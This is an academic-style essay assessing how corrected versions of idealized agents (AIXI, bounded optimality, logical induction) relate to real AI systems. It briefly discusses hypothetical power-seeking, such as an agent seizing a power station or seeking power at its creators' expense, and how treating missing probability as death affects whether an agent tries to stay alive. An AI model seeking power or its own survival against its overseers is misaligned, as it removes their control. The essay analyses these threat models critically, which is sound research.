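Hutter's *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) comes close to this reading. It calls AIXI a gold standard for practical programs to aim at, and says the theory "reduces the conceptual problems to pure computational questions". On that view, the only correction AIXI needs is a limit on its computation. Theorists have since found that they also need to correct its assumptions about other agents, about itself and about what goals an agent can have.

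### Approaching an uncomputable agent

No program can compute AIXI's choices exactly, but programs can approach some uncomputable answers. For example, no general method can determine whether a given program will ever stop, but one can run the program, answer "no" while it runs, and switch to "yes" if it stops. The answer is eventually right, although someone who sees a "no" can't tell whether it is final. Mathematicians call such a problem limit computable. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, argue that any ideal of a perfect agent must be at least limit computable to be useful for guiding practical research.

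AIXI fails this test. One obstacle is ties between actions. If two actions are equally good, a program's estimates of their values may converge on the same number while the action with the higher estimate keeps changing, so the recommendation never settles. Another obstacle is Hutter's original definition of value for an agent with no last step, which counts only futures in which the interaction goes on forever. Leike and Hutter deal with ties by accepting any policy whose value is within a small margin ε of the best, and they replace the original definition with one that adds up rewards step by step. The resulting agent is limit computable.

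The corrected agent gives up at most ε of expected reward compared with AIXI, but it can still behave very differently, because policies with almost the same value can choose different actions. If seizing a power station would raise AIXI's expected reward by less than ε, the corrected agent might or might not seize it. No one can tell how long the program must run before its answer is good. A physicist who ignores the size of a pendulum's swing knows that the error in the period is about 1.6% at 29 degrees, but a user of this agent can't make a similar estimate of the error in the program's current answer.

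Hutter's time-limited version, AIXI*tl*, fixes limits on program length and running time in advance. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) describes it as running every program shorter than $l$ bits for less than $t$ steps on each move, then following the one with the highest provable value. There are about $2^l$ such programs, so a single move takes on the order of $t \cdot 2^l$ steps. With a limit of 1,000 bits, enough for about 125 characters of text, $2^l$ is roughly $10^{301}$. Arbital says that AIXI*tl* needs "an impossibly large finite computer".

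### A version that ran on a workstation

Veness and colleagues built the first approximation of AIXI that a real computer could run by replacing both halves of the formula. Their agent doesn't consider all programs, only rules that predict the next bit of input from a limited number of recent bits, between 32 and 96 in the tests. It averages over these rules, giving simpler ones more weight. Before each move, it simulates a sample of possible futures instead of searching all of them, and runs more simulations of the moves that have looked best so far. It needed between 250 and 25,000 simulations a move to play at or near its best, depending on the game.

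They tested the agent on nine small games without telling it the rules. In one of them, Tiger, a tiger waits behind one of two doors and a pot of gold behind the other. Opening the door to the gold earns 10 points and opening the door to the tiger loses 100. Listening loses 1 point and gives a report of the tiger's position that is correct 85% of the time. After one report, opening the door that seems safe loses 6.5 points on average (0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5). After two reports that agree, the chance of being right rises to 97% and opening that door gains about 6.7 points on average. A player who listens until the reports favor one door by two, then opens it, earns about 1.1 points a move on average. The agent averaged 1.12.

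The table gives results for five of the games. For comparison, Veness and colleagues ran a simpler planner, which tries each possible next move and assumes random play after it.

| Game | Average reward per move | With the simpler planner | Moves of experience | Search time per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 1.12 | 1.11 | 25,000 | 10.6 s |
| Extended Tiger | 3.97 | −0.97 | 50,000 | 12.6 s |
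| Tic-tac-toe, random opponent | 0.60 | 0.59 | 500,000 | 4.1 s |
| Rock-paper-scissors, biased opponent | 0.25 | 0.20 | 10,000 | 2.5 s |
| Kuhn poker (three cards) | 0.06 | 0.06 | 5,000,000 | 0.1 s |

The poker score is the best possible, since no strategy can average more than 1/18 against that opponent. Planning several moves ahead made a large difference only in Extended Tiger, where the agent has to listen while seated and stand up before it can open a door. The hardest test was a version of Pac-Man with about $10^{60}$ states, in which the agent saw only its immediate surroundings. It learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill.

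Other methods have long since overtaken these results, and Veness and colleagues thought it unrealistic to expect their agent to cope with real images or sound. Their work still shows that removing the assumption of unlimited computation changes how the agent behaves as well as how much computation it needs. AIXI explores whenever the information it would gain is worth more than the reward it gives up. The Monte Carlo agent couldn't look far enough ahead to work out what information was worth, so its designers made it act at random some of the time. In Tiger, the chance of a random move started at 99% and fell to about 8% over 25,000 moves.

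### Predicting oneself instead of planning

Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, drops exhaustive planning altogether. The agent has beliefs about its own future behaviour as well as about the environment. For each action it could take now, it estimates how much reward would follow if it took that action and then behaved as it expects itself to behave. It chooses the action with the highest estimate:

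$$a_t = \arg\max_{a} Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h, a)$$

Here $h$ is the history so far, $\xi$ is the weighted mixture of possible environments and $\zeta$ is a similar mixture of policies that the agent might be following. With ten actions and ten possible observations at each step, a plan for ten steps has $10^{20}$ branches, whereas Self-AIXI compares ten numbers. Those numbers are still uncomputable if the mixtures include every program. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), by Cole Wyeth and colleagues, suggests that people arguably plan like this too, since we plan without knowing which strategy we will follow.

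Self-AIXI can behave differently from AIXI, at least for a while. Suppose there is a safe full of money in the next room, and the agent has never managed to open a safe. AIXI would judge going there by the best it could do afterwards. Self-AIXI expects to fumble with the lock, so it may never go and never learn to open it.

*Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) reports that Self-AIXI reaches the same value as AIXI under suitable assumptions, provided it explores enough. Kim and Lee say that the original proof relied on unjustified assumptions. They repair it by again adding occasional random exploration, which AIXI does not use, and prove that the resulting agent comes within a small margin of optimal in the long run.

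### Other agents, and the agent itself

Because AIXI is not among its own hypotheses, two AIXIs in the same game would each face an opponent whose existence they had ruled out. Adding AIXI to the list of hypotheses doesn't help, because the best agent for the longer list would again be missing from it. In 2015 Benja Fallenstein and colleagues avoided this problem with the reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it. Asked whether a program prints 1 with more than a certain probability, the oracle answers correctly if the true probability is higher or lower, and may answer at random if it is exactly equal. This rule handles even a program that asks whether it is more likely than not to print 1, and then does the opposite of what the oracle answers. A definite answer would be false, but the oracle can answer yes or no with equal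 probability, because the program then prints 1 exactly half the time and a random answer is allowed.

Wyeth and colleagues use such oracles to give each agent a "grain of truth", meaning that its beliefs assign at least some probability to what the other agents actually do. Agents with a grain of truth can learn to predict one another. The construction is limit computable, so a program can approach it, although again nobody can say how fast. This correction adds a new result, because ordinary AIXI theory does not guarantee that two equally powerful agents can learn to predict each other.

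*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* builds on both reflective oracles and self-prediction, and removes the boundary between agent and world from the agent's beliefs. Its agent, MUPI, considers whole universes that contain the agent, and predicts its own actions along with its observations. What it does can then be evidence about what others will do. Suppose that MUPI plays a prisoner's dilemma against another agent, with these points for MUPI:

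| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| MUPI cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| MUPI defects | 5 | 1 |

An agent that treats the other's choice as fixed will defect, because defecting earns more whatever the other does. If MUPI instead believes that the other will make the same choice as itself with probability $p$, cooperating is worth $3p$ and defecting is worth $5(1-p) + p = 5 - 4p$. Cooperation is better when $p$ is above 5/7, or about 71%. Against an exact copy, $p$ is close to 1, so MUPI cooperates. MUPI also has a reason to expect similar agents. A program that describes a universe with two similar agents can use much of the same code for both, so it is shorter and gets more weight.

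This reverses a conclusion about behaviour, but the reversal depends on the decision theory as well as the embedding. MUPI follows evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best news to learn one had taken. Causal decision theory counts only what an action brings about, so it recommends defecting even against a copy. Wyeth and colleagues note that a different definition of $Q$ would make Self-AIXI follow a kind of causal decision theory instead of an evidential one. Correcting AIXI's boundary therefore requires theorists to take a side in a philosophical dispute, whereas the correction for the angle of a pendulum's swing follows from mechanics that physicists already accept.

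### Goals other than reward

AIXI can pursue only reward. Wyeth and Hutter let it pursue any goal that can be expressed as a continuous utility function of its history, such as being surprised as often as possible. Maximizing expected reward is then a special case. This generalization exposes a gap in AIXI's beliefs. Some of the programs AIXI considers eventually stop producing output, so its probabilities for the next observation can add up to less than 1. A designer who assigns utilities to histories has to decide what the missing probability means.

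One answer is that it is the agent's chance of dying. Wyeth and Hutter give an example with two actions. The first pays 1 point. The second pays 2 points, but each use carries a 50% chance that everything ends before the payment arrives. A reward at step $t$ counts for $2^{-t}$ of its face value. Always choosing the safe action is worth

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} 2^{-t} \cdot 1 = 1$$

and always choosing the dangerous one is worth

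$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} 2^{-t} \cdot 2^{-t} \cdot 2 = \tfrac{2}{3}$$

so the agent should play safe. Another common treatment scales the probabilities back up until they add up to 1. The chance of an early end then vanishes from the calculation, the dangerous policy is worth 2, and the agent should take it every time. A choice that looks like mathematical housekeeping decides whether the agent tries to stay alive.

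Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability usually matches a real chance of death. They suggest that it is equally natural to treat it as ignorance and assume the worst. Doing so gives the standard values in this example and is somewhat easier to compute in general. They hope that goals that designers can specify will help with alignment. They show how to define an agent for such a goal, but not which goals, if any, would keep it from seeking power.

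### Training networks to predict like AIXI

AIXI's beliefs come from Solomonoff induction, which predicts a sequence by weighing every program that could have produced it. In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) trained neural networks to imitate this method. They generated random programs, ran them, and trained the networks to predict the output symbol by symbol. If each bit of a program is chosen by a coin toss, a particular 10-bit program turns up on average once in 1,024 attempts, which is the weight Solomonoff induction gives it. A network with the lowest possible average surprise on the output of such programs would make the same predictions as Solomonoff induction. The computationally demanding sum over programs takes place during training, so the finished network needs only the sequence to make its predictions.

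The programs were written in a language with seven instructions. Each ran for up to 1,000 steps with 200 memory cells and printed at most 256 symbols. Grau-Moya and colleagues trained five types of network in three sizes, each on about 64 million sequences. Nobody can compute the ideal predictions for arbitrary programs, so they also trained networks on a simpler source for which the best predictor is known. On that source, the largest transformer (the type of network behind language models) and the largest LSTM (an older type that reads one symbol at a time) matched the best predictor.

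Larger networks predicted better on the random programs, and all of them beat a loose benchmark calculated from the programs. Transformers trained only on this data also became slightly more accurate on 15 unrelated tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings. But the transformers failed on sequences four times as long as those in training, while the LSTMs did better. Solomonoff induction does not have this weakness, and Grau-Moya and colleagues say they cannot guarantee that their networks share its universality.

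Language models learn from human writing instead of random programs, but the same reasoning applies to them. Pretraining rewards a model for working out what kind of text it is reading and predicting accordingly. Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*, suggest that such models may be among the most practical approximations of Solomonoff induction so far. They also cite contrary evidence from Fabian Falck and colleagues, who found that leading language models systematically violate a condition of Bayesian reasoning. If a Bayesian reasoner thinks a coin has a 70% chance of landing heads, imagines ten more tosses and updates on them, its forecast should still be 70% on average. Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues reply that the theory predicts Bayesian behaviour only from a perfectly trained network. *Large Language Models are Shannon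 Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) rejects the comparison in its title.

Li and Teng (2026) prove in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* that imperfect training can cause larger errors in a particular environment than on average. Let $\eta$ be the network's extra log loss over a whole sequence, in bits, compared with the ideal predictor. Averaged over all environments using the ideal predictor's weights, the extra squared error is at most about $0.69\,\eta$. In a single environment with weight $w$, it can be on the order of $\eta/w$. Each extra bit in the environment's program halves the weight and so doubles the possible error.

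Their proof describes a predictor that goes wrong in this way. It matches the ideal predictor except after one rare opening, when it guesses 50–50 for a long time. Suppose the opening has a probability of one in a billion and $\eta$ is 0.001 bits. The predictor can then guess 50–50 for a million steps without exceeding $\eta$. In an environment that always begins with that opening and is perfectly predictable afterwards, each guess adds 0.5 to the squared error, for a total of 500,000. The ideal predictor's total squared error in an environment with a weight of one in a billion is at most about 21.

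Li and Teng show that such predictors exist but don't claim that training produces them. Their remedy is to train more on the rare cases that matter. If a family of environments makes up 1% of the training data, the possible extra error there is on the order of $100\,\eta$ plus a small constant, however rare the family was before. Still, many questions about AI safety concern situations that seldom come up in training, where a network's average closeness to the ideal guarantees little.

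### AIXI as an upper bound

Genewein and colleagues, in *From AGI to ASI*, use AIXI in a way that doesn't depend on successful corrections. They measure intelligence with the Legg-Hutter score, named after Shane Legg and Hutter:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is agent $\pi$'s expected reward in environment $\mu$, and $K(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest program for that environment. AIXI has the highest possible score by definition. Genewein and colleagues place human-level AI and superintelligence lower on the same scale. They reason about the future upward from present systems and downward from AIXI.

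Engineers use the Carnot limit in a similar way. No engine running between 600 and 300 kelvins can turn more than half of its heat into work. This limit holds even though nobody can build the ideal engine. Genewein and colleagues make a similar comparison when they say that thermodynamics does not immediately yield a recipe for a combustion engine.

The Carnot limit, however, applies to every individual engine, while AIXI's score is an average over all computable environments. In the earlier example with two possible programs, AIXI took action B and earned nothing if the first environment was the real one, while a crude agent that always took action A earned 0.2. Genewein and colleagues accept that a specialized system may beat AIXI on a particular set of tests, and claim only that AIXI eventually wins as the tests become more general. We live in one world, or at least a narrow range of possible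 ones, so the bound doesn't rule out a machine that does better here than AIXI. It also doesn't constrain how a machine below the bound would behave.

### Where the corrections lead

| Corrected model | What it removes | What it keeps | Effect on behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI within ε of the best | Exact optimality | No limit on running time | May follow any policy that is nearly as good |
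| AIXI*tl* | Infinite computation | Exhaustive search | Limited to what short, fast programs can do |
| Monte Carlo AIXI | Unaffordable computation | Agent outside the world | Explores at random and misses longer patterns |
| Self-AIXI | Exhaustive planning | Uncomputable beliefs | Nearly optimal in the long run if it explores |
| AIXI with a reflective oracle | The absence of equals | An oracle no computer has | Can learn to predict its equals |
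| MUPI | The boundary, in the agent's beliefs | The oracle | Cooperates with its copy |
| AIXI with general utilities | Reward as the only goal | Uncomputable beliefs | Depends on the goal and on how it treats death |
| Trained predictors | Uncomputable beliefs | No account of action | Close to ideal on average, perhaps far off in rare cases |

Of these corrections, AIXI*tl* comes closest to changing only the amount of computation required, though nobody can run it. The others also change what the agent does or what theorists can conclude about it, so not all of AIXI's false assumptions are small errors in an otherwise correct model.

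The corrections to AIXI also don't combine as the pendulum's do. A physicist can allow for a wide swing and air resistance in the same equation. Of the agents above, the one that runs on a workstation is still outside its world, while the one that is part of its world needs an oracle. MUPI does combine two earlier corrections, but in the part of the theory furthest from anything a computer can run. A defender of the Galilean reading may answer that the work is young and that someone will eventually design an agent that is part of its world and can run on a computer. That is possible, but so far it is a hope about future research, and it gives no estimate of how large the remaining corrections will be.

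The corrections bring AIXI closest to present-day systems in prediction. Pretraining and Solomonoff induction pursue the same objective, and theorists can at least bound the gap between them. The resemblance is weaker for action. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* points out that language-model agents resemble MUPI, because a single network predicts both actions and observations. But it also notes that when developers then train such a model with reinforcement learning, they typically use the predictor only as a starting point for the policy. The model then learns to repeat what earned reward in the past, whereas Monte Carlo AIXI, Self-AIXI and MUPI all choose actions by forecasting their consequences. A trained network may have learned to do something similar internally, but this training method doesn't require it. An engineer who followed the corrections to their end would therefore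 build a different kind of machine from today's models. The claim that AIXI would seek power at its creators' expense rests on how it chooses actions, which is the part of the theory that the corrections support least.

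## Galilean idealization: from expected utility to agents with limited computation

Theorists can also start with the expected-utility maximizer and make it more realistic. Its definition does not specify how the agent finds the best action, so they can keep the idea of doing as well as possible and add the limits of a real computer.

### The best program for a given machine

A chess program that follows every line of play to the end would find the right move, but it might take $10^{50}$ times too long. Under tournament rules it would lose on time. A perfectly rational player would allow for the clock, but no real computer can find perfect moves that quickly. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), therefore propose a different standard, bounded optimality. An agent is bounded-optimal if no other program that its machine can run would do better on average:

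$$l_{\text{opt}} = \arg\max_{l \in \mathcal{L}_M} V(l, M, \mathbf{E})$$

Here $M$ is the machine, $\mathcal{L}_M$ is the set of programs it can run, and $V$ is the average utility of running program $l$ across the environments $\mathbf{E}$. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold $2^{2^{26}}$ different programs. Because that number is finite, at least one of them must be the best at tournament chess, although nobody knows which.

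Suppose that acting now is worth 7, and that thinking first leads to an action worth 10, minus any value lost by thinking. If thinking loses 2, thinking first is worth 8 and the agent should think. If it loses 4, thinking first is worth 6 and the agent should act now. An ideal agent always gets 10, because it loses nothing by thinking.

The agent may not know the cost in advance. Say that it is 2 half the time and 4 the other half, and that finding out costs $c$:

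| Program | When thought costs 2 | When thought costs 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always act | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Always think | 8 | 6 | 7 |
| Check the cost, then choose | 8 − c | 7 − c | 7.5 − c |

Checking is worthwhile only if the time it takes lowers utility by less than 0.5. The agent could first consider whether checking is worthwhile, but that takes time too, so it would have to consider whether that is worthwhile, and so on without end. Russell and Subramanian avoid this regress by comparing whole programs instead of single decisions. The designer compares the programs beforehand, and the agent runs the best one.

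Limits on computation can change what an agent should do as well as how well it does. In one example, an agent has three procedures that take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and produce actions worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. If the deadline is exactly 10 seconds, the agent should run the slowest. If the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in that period, the slowest procedure has only a 30% chance of finishing and yields 0.21 on average. Running the fastest and then the middle one yields 0.25.

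These limits sometimes reverse a conclusion. In a prisoner's dilemma that lasts a fixed number of rounds, the only equilibrium for players with unlimited computation is to defect. Russell and Subramanian cite Abraham Neyman's theorem that players with limited memory can reach an essentially cooperative equilibrium.

For simple agents, this theory gives an error estimate like the one physicists have for a pendulum. Russell and Subramanian study agents that learn a set of procedures and run them in sequence, such as a machine that reads addresses and sorts mail. If the learned procedures are within 0.02 of the best available, and the agent's estimates of their quality are within 0.01, then with high probability the whole agent is within 0.04 of optimal. But each letter is a separate problem, and they expect strict bounded optimality to be hard to achieve when there are more programs to choose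 from. They also suspect, without proof, that agents that would be ideal given enough time are poor starting points for designing bounded ones.

Cognitive scientists apply a similar idea to people. In resource-rational analysis, which Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths set out in 2020, researchers work out which mental procedure best balances the quality of its results against the time and effort it takes, and treat that procedure as a hypothesis about how people think. A rule of thumb that sometimes misleads may be the best procedure by this measure. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, suggest analysing AI systems in the same way. This would require evidence that training finds procedures close to the best a network can run.

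### Dropping logical omniscience

Bounded optimality concerns which program to run, and leaves open what a limited reasoner should believe about a calculation it hasn't finished. Logical omniscience would require the reasoner to be as sure of the 87,653rd digit of π as it is that 1 + 1 = 2.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) replaces this requirement with a weaker one. It treats a reasoner's probabilities as market prices. A share in a mathematical statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if false, so a probability of 30% means that anyone can buy or sell a share for 30 cents. Meanwhile, a theorem prover slowly produces proofs. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no efficient trader can make unlimited profits from it while risking a limited amount. Efficient here means that a computer can generate the trader's strategy in polynomial time.

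Many good properties follow from this condition. For example, every price must eventually settle. If a price kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60, a trader could repeatedly buy a share when it was low and sell it when it was high, making at least 20 cents per cycle. The settled prices are also logically consistent. If nobody can efficiently predict distant digits of π, the reasoner learns to give a probability of about 10% to each claim that a particular distant digit is a 7.

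The algorithm that Garrabrant and colleagues provide can in principle run on an ordinary computer. Each day it combines the strategies of a growing set of traders, then looks for prices at which the combined strategy can make almost no profit. They call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". Its main weakness is speed, and they prove that no program can calculate how long a logical inductor will take to become, say, 99% sure of each provable statement. Such a program would let us work out which statements have proofs, which logicians have shown to be impossible in general. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that the theory puts no upper limit on what a bounded reasoner can do and gives no useful estimate of how much computation a task will need.

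A logical inductor also doesn't make decisions. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, report that inserting its probabilities into the expected-utility formula fails, because the agent must also judge what would have happened if it had acted differently. Acting at random would solve the problem, but they don't think rationality should require it.

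They instead describe a boundedly rational inductive agent (BRIA), which learns from a long series of decisions. In each round, it chooses an option and estimates the reward it will get. It also has a list of hypotheses, each of which specifies an option and a predicted reward. The agent must meet two conditions. In the long run, its estimates must not exceed its rewards on average. And if a hypothesis's predicted reward keeps exceeding the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing the hypothesis by choosing its option, and the total rewards from these tests must fall further and further short of the total predicted.

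Suppose that in every round the agent can take a sure payment $x$ or a bet that pays 0 or 1 depending on a distant binary digit of π. One hypothesis recommends the sure payment and promises exactly $x$. The payment always matches the promise, so the agent cannot keep rejecting this hypothesis and must raise its estimates to at least $x$. Another hypothesis recommends the bet and promises 0.49. If the digits are unpredictable, the bet pays 0.5 on average, which is more than promised, so the estimates must also rise to at least 0.49. Since the agent must earn what it estimates, it learns to bet when $x$ is below one half and to take the payment when $x$ is above it. Standard decision theory, by contrast, recommends only that the agent calculate the digit.

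Some decisions have no consistent answer for a logically omniscient agent. Suppose option A gives a reward of 0.5, and option B gives 1 if the agent's program chooses A and 0 otherwise. An agent that knows which option it will choose then finds the other one better, because B is worth 1 if it will choose A and 0 if it will choose B. A BRIA learns to choose A, because it gets 0 whenever it tries B. The corrected model gives an answer where the ideal model gives none, so that answer can't approximate ideal behaviour.

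Oesterheld and colleagues prove that a BRIA needs only slightly more computation than the hypotheses on its list. They also prove that if some option always gives at least a certain reward, and an efficient program can identify that option, the agent's average reward will be at least that high in the limit. But the agent isn't guaranteed to choose well by any particular time. It is also designed to learn to maximize the reward in the current round, whatever the consequences for later rounds.

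### Dropping complete preferences

More computation wouldn't necessarily give an agent complete preferences. The person who cannot rank law and music may have thought about the choice for years. One way to model this person is to use two utility functions and count an option as better only if both agree:

| | Law | Law with an extra $1,000 | Music |
|---|---|---|---|
| First utility function | 8 | 8.1 | 6 |
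| Second utility function | 5 | 5.1 | 7 |

The extra money improves the law career on both scales, but neither version of it beats music on both.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that rationality doesn't require complete preferences, and that agents with incomplete preferences can avoid exploitation by never accepting an option worse than one they have turned down. If so, completeness is optional in the ideal, and an agent that lacks it isn't necessarily making a mistake.

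They also cite Modibo Camara's result that, for a large class of utility functions, an agent with limited time can't satisfy the axioms of rational choice and still maximize its utility, even approximately. It can approximately maximize its utility if it violates the axioms. Pressure to perform well might therefore keep an agent from satisfying them.

A model with incomplete preferences also predicts less. If we know an agent's beliefs and its single utility function, we can predict its choice except when options tie. With two utility functions, we can rule out only the options that are worse than some alternative on both.

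### When maximization is only approximate

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, ask what an observer can predict about an agent in a new environment after watching it in a familiar one. They first assume that the agent has correct beliefs about the effects of its actions in the familiar environment and maximizes expected utility according to those beliefs. They then relax these assumptions.

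In their main example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, and every patient has one of two levels of blood pressure. The AI will now treat patients who take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at one level. Suppose that a share $q$ of the earlier patients had this level, and that among them treatment A helped a share $a$ and treatment B a share $b$. The observer doesn't know what the AI believes would have happened to the other patients at this level. At worst for A, it believes that A would have helped none of them and B all of them. So, in the AI's own view, A's advantage over B is at least

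$$qa - \big[qb + (1-q)\big]$$

If this number is positive, the observer can rule out B for a perfect maximizer. An approximate maximizer may overlook small differences, so to rule out B for it, the number has to exceed a margin $\lambda$, the smallest advantage that the AI reliably acts on. With $q = 0.9$, $a = 0.8$ and $b = 0.3$, the advantage is at least 0.35, and the prediction holds for any margin below that. With $q = 0.6$, the number falls to −0.10, and the observer can't rule out B even for a perfect maximizer.

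In Bellot and colleagues' example, the number is −0.4. If the AI's beliefs about the familiar environment may be slightly wrong, it falls to about −0.55. If the AI instead pursues a proxy that is satisfied in at least 90% of the cases with a good outcome, it is −0.64. If the observer has no idea how the proxy relates to the outcome, or doesn't know how the new environment differs from the familiar one, it is −1, which means that the AI's past behaviour is no help.

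Levine describes a related theorem by Richens and Everitt. If an agent makes nearly the best choice after each of a large family of changes to its environment, one can work out an approximately correct causal model of that environment from its choices. The possible error shrinks to zero as the agent's choices approach the best ones. In both results, a small departure from perfect maximization has a small effect on what one can infer, but neither result shows how large the departure is in a real system.

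### Do these corrections justify the ideal?

The philosophers Tarja Knuuttila and Mary Morgan argued in 2019 that scientists can't simply reverse an idealization. Modellers often begin with a simple model and add details. They seldom begin with the whole real situation and simplify it, so they have no list of removed details to restore. This describes agent theory well. Von Neumann and Morgenstern began with conditions on preferences, and nobody derived AIXI by removing the limits of a working AI system.

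Luo and Chua agree that fully reversing an idealization is impossible, since even physicists have no complete description of the world to return to. They reply that a model only needs to be close enough, for the purpose at hand, to something more realistic, which may itself be idealized. They describe several ways to show that a model is close enough.

One way to relate an idealized model to a more realistic one is to vary a parameter within a family of models, as when the corrections to the ideal gas law shrink to zero. The margin $\lambda$ works in the same way. The corrected AIXI that comes within ε of the best value fits this pattern only in part, because its value approaches the ideal but its actions may not. Logical induction also has a limit, in which beliefs become consistent, but nobody can calculate how far away it is.

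Where no such parameter is available, physicists check whether a feature of the idealized model also appears in more realistic ones. The first models of black holes assumed perfect symmetry, and many physicists suspected that this assumption caused the singularities in them. Later theorems showed that singularities arise without perfect symmetry. In agent theory, resistance to exploitation passes a similar test. Expected-utility maximizers, logical inductors, BRIAs and some agents with incomplete preferences all have it in some form, although a logical inductor can lose a limited amount of money and is safe only from traders with limited computation. This is a success for the theory, but agents with opposite goals can all resist exploitation, so knowing that an agent does so doesn't help much in predicting what it will do.

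Luo and Chua also allow comparisons between fields. For example, physicists can argue that gravitational waves carry energy because they resemble electromagnetic waves in their physical behaviour as well as their mathematics. Applying resource-rational analysis to AI would be a comparison of this kind, but so far it is a proposal, and its proponents would need to argue separately that network training resembles human learning.

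The last procedure is to refine a model repeatedly and see whether its predictions get closer to measurements. Early calculations from Newton's law of gravity gave only about half the observed rate at which the Moon's elongated orbit turns. Alexis Clairaut carried the calculation further and accounted for the rest. But refinements to Niels Bohr's model of the atom left errors that nobody could remove, and physicists gave it up. Agent theory has made the least progress with this procedure. The corrections to AIXI and expected utility are supported mainly by proofs, and no series of predictions about how trained systems act has improved with each correction. Veness and colleagues did measure their agent's scores, but they had built that agent to follow the theory.

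### What the Galilean reading supports today

Someone who treats ideal agents as Galilean idealizations can draw some conditional conclusions about a trained system. Suppose tests show that the system correctly predicts the effects of its actions, chooses according to a known measure of success, and reliably takes the better option when the difference exceeds some margin. If a new situation differs from the tests in a known way, we can infer that the system will avoid any option whose disadvantage is certain to exceed that margin, provided the margin stays the same. We need evidence that these conditions hold for the particular system, and can't assume they do just because it is highly capable.

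Conclusions about long-term behaviour have much less support. The mail sorter treats each letter as a separate problem, a BRIA considers only the current round, and Bellot and colleagues analyse one decision at a time. These results come closer to real systems than AIXI does, but they leave out long-term planning, which is central to the argument that AIXI would seek power. Russell and Subramanian list delayed rewards among the extensions still to be made. A theorist may yet show that a bounded agent planning months ahead would act much like an ideal one. For now, a Galilean who predicts that a trained system will behave like an ideal agent over months or years can't say how large the error might be.

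## As-if models: expected utility as a description of behaviour only

Someone who predicts that an AI system will maximize expected utility may mean only that it will act as if it calculated utilities, whether or not anything inside it does. People who use an as-if model make claims about the system's behaviour but not about the process that produces it. They have no description of that process to correct, so the difficulties of the Galilean reading don't arise for them as long as their predictions come true. Economists have argued about such models since 1953, when Milton Friedman published a defence of them.

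### Leaves, billiard players and firms

Friedman was answering critics who had asked businessmen how they set prices. According to economic theory, a firm expands production until one more unit would cost as much to make as it would bring in. The businessmen did not describe doing this. Friedman replied that economists should judge a theory by its predictions about the phenomena it is meant to explain. The theory of the firm is meant to explain market prices and quantities, so by that standard managers' reports of their own reasoning do not test it.

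In Friedman's best-known example, an expert billiard player shoots as if solving the equations that give the best path for each ball. Nobody believes that players do this, but a player who couldn't somehow reach much the same result wouldn't be an expert. Likewise, a tree's leaves are positioned as if each one sought the most sunlight it could get, given its neighbours' positions, and could move there at once. This hypothesis correctly predicts that leaves are usually denser on the south side of a tree, but less so if something shades that side. The actual cause is that leaves grow better where there is more light, without seeking it.

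On this account, firms maximize profit for a similar reason. Managers may set prices by habit or guesswork, but firms whose prices are close to the most profitable ones expand, while the others lose money and eventually close. The market thus selects firms that act like maximizers, however their managers make decisions.

Friedman thought an as-if model works only in some circumstances. The formula for a fall in a vacuum is accurate for a ball dropped from a roof. For a ball dropped from an aeroplane, it gives a time of 25 seconds for the first 10,000 feet, but the real time is noticeably longer, even though the air is thinner at that height. We therefore have to test the formula to find out where it works, rather than judge by how close the air is to a vacuum. Friedman counted the list of circumstances in which the formula works as part of the hypothesis.

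### Four replies to Friedman

Herbert Simon (1963), in *Testability and Approximation*, objected that nobody had made the observation on which Friedman's defence relied, that firms operate at the most profitable point. To check this, an economist would have to know where that point is, and economists are no better at finding it than firms are. The appeal to market selection has the same weakness, since we cannot identify the profit-maximizers and check that they are the ones that survive. The evidence economists did have showed that managers cannot make the required calculations. Simon proposed replacing the false assumptions about managers with true ones and building a new theory of markets on them.

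In *Why Look Under the Hood?*, the philosopher Daniel Hausman (1992) accepts Friedman's goal for the sake of argument but rejects the conclusion Friedman draws from it. He points out that even if a good used car is one that drives safely, economically and comfortably, a test drive isn't the only way to judge it, because the drive is a small sample of how the car will perform. A mechanic who looks at the engine can tell the buyer more, especially if the buyer plans to use the car in new conditions. Hausman allows that some faults don't matter (a broken air conditioner is no problem in Alaska) and that a long record of trouble-free driving makes the inspection less important.

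Friedman's leaves illustrate Hausman's point. If someone turned a potted tree around, leaves that sought sunlight and could move at once would rearrange themselves by the afternoon, but real leaves stay roughly where they grew. The sunlight-seeking hypothesis and the growth hypothesis make the same predictions about trees that nobody moves, but only the growth hypothesis correctly predicts what happens to the turned tree.

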